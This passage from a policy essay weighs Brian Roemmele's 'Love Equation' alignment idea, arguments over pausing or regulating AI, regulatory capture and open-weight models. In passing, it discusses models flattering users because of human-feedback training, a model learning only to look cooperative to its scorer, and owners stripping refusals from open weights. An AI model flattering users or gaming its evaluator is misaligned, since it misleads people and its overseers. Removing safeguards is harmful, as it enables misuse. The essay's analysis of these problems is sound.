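where C and D apparently stand for cooperation and defection, E for something like empathy or love, and β for a constant that sets the pace. If C and D stay fixed, the solution is E(t) = E₀e^(β(C−D)t). In words, love grows exponentially when cooperation exceeds defection and withers when it doesn't. This is the mathematics of compound interest, and it could describe a great many things. A developer who trained a language model on it would have to score cooperation in each output, and the model might only learn to look cooperative to whatever does the scoring.

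Nobody appears to have published a test of the equation. Roemmele reports no comparison between the models that supervise his Zero-Human Company and the same models running without the equation. He could make that comparison fairly easily by putting both versions through existing tests of how agents behave.

In April 2026, he also recommended training AI on texts from 1870 to 1970, together with the Love Equation. He argues that paper and ink cost money, and that authors had reputations to lose. The notes to an episode on "trendslop", the fashionable and interchangeable advice that researchers got when they asked AI about business strategy, attribute the problem to "internet sewage" from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. They give the size of the offline material as 74.25 petabytes. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books, which would fill 0.13 petabytes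 at a megabyte of plain text each, so his figure makes more sense if it counts scanned images.

This is hard to reconcile with his insistence in 2023 that a model needs the bad and the ugly. He could answer that a century that included eugenics and two world wars provides plenty of both. A bigger problem is that he also blames the data for sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) traced that partly to human feedback, because raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. A model trained on Victorian books could pick up the same habit if its developer then trained it on such ratings.

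Roemmele says he has solved alignment, so he evidently thinks it matters. But he objects to companies deciding which values a model gets, and would rather have the Love Equation in a model that its owner controls. If training did instill the Love Equation in an open-weight model, though, the owner could probably remove it, much as Arditi and colleagues removed refusals.

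## Would pausing or regulating AI protect the public or the largest companies?

Roemmele has little faith in regulators. In 2023 he said that legislators were not looking at privacy, the danger he stresses most, and that regulators had frightened companies into adding disclaimers to their chatbots' answers. In the Future Commerce interview he warned listeners against handing AI to other people "as if they know better than you". When he advises companies to train their staff to use AI safely, he says he means safe "in only one regard", that company data must not leak.

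He does want some law, though. In the last minutes of the Petersonsphere transcript, he and Peterson agree that people need a "bill of digital rights", because AI can already imitate a person's face and voice. Roemmele asks which courts would hear a victim's case and what remedies the victim would have. Such a right is worth little unless a government enforces it against companies, so he can't object to all regulation of AI.

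Critics of the AI safety movement often accuse it of fear-mongering, and accuse AI companies of using that fear to obtain rules that suit them. Roemmele makes neither charge in the two interviews. The charges need separate answers, because a sincere warning can still lead to a rule that helps the wrong people.

### Who gains from fear?

In a letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng listed possible motives for warning about AI. Investors may pay more for a company whose product could supposedly destroy the world, alarming statements attract attention, and strict rules create customers for firms that sell help with compliance. As an example of the last motive, he cited a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety law of 2024. He evidently meant Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who had co-founded a company that tests AI systems. Hendrycks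 had announced in July, some months before Ng's letter, that he was giving up his stake.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt was harsher in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published a few weeks after the pause letter. She argued that Sam Altman's talk of danger was marketing for OpenAI, and that campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky were selling the panic itself. She also noted that Elon Musk's foundation supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euro budget for 2021. Musk also had a commercial interest, since he incorporated xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, the month the letter appeared. By June he was saying he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause, as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023).

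Musk was not typical of the people who signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories mostly wanted to give developers an excuse for caution, push regulators to act and get the public's attention.

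The sample is small, and people with something to hide are less likely to answer a student's questions about their motives. Still, the interviews weaken both sides' arguments. These signatories were not promoting fear of an apocalypse, but the letter's tens of thousands of signatures are also poor evidence that experts expected one. Many of the signatories interviewed shared Roemmele's fear of corporate power. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, came close to Roemmele's own complaint: he did not want any small group to decide how a model responds to people all over the world.

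Some people also make personal sacrifices to warn about AI. Charles reported, for example, that Bilal Chughtai had quit Google DeepMind. People who play down the danger have interests too. Ng's businesses teach and fund AI development, and Roemmele sells advice on using it. Ng concedes that motives are hard to guess and says he would rather argue about what a policy would do.

### How a rule can favor a large company

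A fixed cost can be enough to cause regulatory capture, even if no regulator is corrupt. If a law made every AI developer spend $5 million on tests and paperwork, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. The smaller developer may give up, and the larger one comes out ahead despite the expense if the law removes enough competition.

An exemption can reverse the effect. If the law covers only projects above $100 million, the small developer pays nothing while its large competitor still pays $5 million. The disadvantage then falls on developers near the threshold. A developer whose project grows from $99 million to $101 million would pay $5 million in compliance costs for spending $2 million more on training. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* calls this a "regulatory cliff" and argues that it threatens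 open-weight models as they catch up with the leaders.

Liability is a harder problem for open-weight models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but one that publishes the weights cannot control what others do with them, however much it spends on compliance. A law that holds developers responsible for other people's modifications therefore burdens open developers more, even if its terms are the same for everyone.

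### What the companies have lobbied for

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain capability level. This is the best single piece of evidence for the capture theory, since OpenAI would have been among the few companies ready to apply. Within a week, however, OpenAI proposed that companies and open-source projects should need no license or audit for systems below a high capability threshold. OpenAI then lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act and opposed SB 1047. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

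California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, which is some evidence that it would not have favored the largest companies. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and several industry associations opposed the law.

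The EU's AI Act also eases its rules for open models, exempting their developers from some documentation duties unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, says the quality-management systems required by the Act can cost up to €330,000. That would hurt a start-up that sells hiring software, which the law classes as high-risk, but the requirement does not apply to someone who only publishes a small language model.

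Most of the industry's political money has gone toward fighting strict rules. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own committees. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* calls for a pause on state AI laws to give Congress time to write a national framework. According to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, no comprehensive federal law yet exists to replace those state laws.

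This record is evidence against the claim that large companies frighten governments into regulating them. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture, though, because a company can also benefit from a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws.

The simple story fits Anthropic best. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The accusation followed a dispute over open-weight models. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions. PPC Land counted 77 organizations that signed a letter defending open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026),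 the signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban and that a ban would only protect American companies from competition. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. But he also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Both measures would slow the Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. He justifies them on military grounds, and they could well serve both military and commercial purposes.

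Frightening a government can also hurt the company that does it. In 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on security grounds, and Anthropic responded by temporarily disabling Fable for all users. A company that used fear purely as a commercial strategy would not have wanted that result.

### Would a pause have worked?

Supporters of a pause argue that AI is developing faster than the rules and safety methods needed to control it. The pause letter, reproduced in *FLI open letter* (2023), says that society has "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and its notes give human cloning as an example. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), the physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted AI to be regulated like medicine. A drug company must convince regulators that a new medicine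 is safe before selling it, however long that takes. Tegmark thought governments could enforce a similar rule for AI by tracking the large data centers that train the most powerful models. These centers use so much electricity that they are visible from space.

No company stopped. Tegmark blamed competition, and compared the companies to drivers racing through fog toward a cliff because there is a lot of money at the edge. Benjamin Kuipers, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said the companies did not trust each other to stop.

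Suppose that two laboratories each score 3 points if both pause and 1 if both race, and that if only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. Each scores more by racing, whether the other pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). So both race and score 1, although both would have preferred 3. With a penalty of 2 points for racing, racing would score 2 and pausing 3 if the other laboratory paused, and racing would score −1 and pausing 0 if it raced, so both would pause. But the penalty works only if somebody can detect cheating and punish it.

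The pause seems unlikely to have protected the largest companies. It would have limited the few that could train something more powerful than GPT-4, while everyone else could have kept building up to that level. OpenAI would have kept the best product on the market for six more months, but its competitors could have used the time to catch up. The only obvious commercial winner would have been a newcomer like Musk's xAI.

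Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, collected the main objections the day after the letter appeared. Ng called the pause "a terrible idea" because it would require governments to stop a technology they did not understand. Others said that it would do nothing about the harms AI was already causing, or that China would keep developing AI. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" (Fortune, 2023).

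Tegmark answered the objection about China by saying that its government is stricter with technology companies than Washington is, and does not want one of them to build something that could overthrow it. That gives China a reason to control its own laboratories, but not to hold them back while American ones continue. The objection has also grown stronger. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, so a six-month pause by the United States alone could erase its lead.

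Another difficulty is that researchers would keep finding ways to train better models with fewer chips during a pause. Progress might then jump when the pause ended, and a limit on data centers would restrict AI development less each year. Tegmark himself expects powerful AI to need far less hardware eventually, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

A voluntary six-month pause in 2023 would probably have achieved little, though the call for one did get politicians talking, which Tegmark says was his main aim. A pause that several governments could verify, and that lasted until developers met agreed safety standards, would be much more useful, but nobody has yet built the means to enforce one. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause. This would help companies that want to stop but don't trust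 their competitors, but it would not bind companies that refused to join.

### What local AI can protect

Roemmele's alternative is to give people their own AI as a defense against stronger corporate and government systems. Local AI helps with privacy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that open weights matter wherever data cannot leave the premises, as with classified or legally privileged material. Open weights also make users less dependent on a supplier. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable when the company disabled it, but no company can disable a model that someone has already downloaded.

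Roemmele's plans for the data are less reassuring. He wants owners to sell advertisers brief, limited access to their personal records, and told Future Commerce that this could earn them thousands of dollars a month. By most estimates, American advertisers spent less than $400 billion in 2023. All of that, split among 260 million adults, would give each about $130 a month. Even that amount would tempt many people to sell the privacy that local AI is meant to protect.

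It is less clear that local AI spreads power. Roemmele cited a leaked 2023 Google memo, "We Have No Moat", which argued that small open models were catching up with the big companies' models. Kimi K3 suggests that the memo was partly right. But the strongest open models are large. Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want a model like that have to run it on somebody else's server, which is the arrangement Roemmele distrusts. He also predicts that AI will soon produce a trillion-dollar company with five people, which would be an extreme concentration of wealth.

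Amodei points out that nobody can withdraw a model's weights after their release. This protects users, but it also makes mistakes irreversible. Arditi and colleagues found that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals. When Albergotti asked whether smaller models were encouraging, Tegmark compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. The comparison was far-fetched for the programs Roemmele was recommending at the time, but it becomes more reasonable as open models improve. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, ten million users would include about ten such people.

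Supporters of open models reply that defenders get the same tools. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* repeats a programmers' saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. This works fairly well for software, because developers can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei doubts that it works for biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a virus takes to spread. He concludes that developers should test for such dangers before release. The data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tried might let developers publish a useful model with little knowledge of pathogens.

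A personal model could help its owner spot a scam, check a contract or detect manipulation by a company. But it couldn't stop a laboratory from losing control of a much stronger system, or prevent a neighbor from using another model to help make a virus. Those dangers can affect people no matter what they run at home, so local AI can supplement public safeguards but can't replace them.

### Resilience as a middle position

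Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer an alternative to both the pause and Roemmele's self-reliance in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation depends mostly on how fast people and organizations change. For instance, AI might design a new drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

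They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on alignment or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They consider resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defense. For AI, this could include hospitals that can keep operating during a cyberattack, faster repair of software flaws and early detection of new diseases. These measures would help whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all.

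The argument's weak point is its assumption that human institutions will keep setting the pace of change. Kapoor and colleagues cite their own tests, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap closes, an AI system might act faster than institutions can respond, and resilience would offer little protection against a system that could defeat every attempt to recover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this outcome, so they want to prevent such a system from being built.

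For lesser disasters, resilience is easier to defend than either a pause or an unrestricted right to publish weights, because it doesn't depend on every developer behaving well. It also fits Roemmele's belief that people can adapt to dangerous technology. But he trusts individuals and their discernment, and resilience also requires disease surveillance and working hospitals, which individuals can't provide without public money and competent governments.
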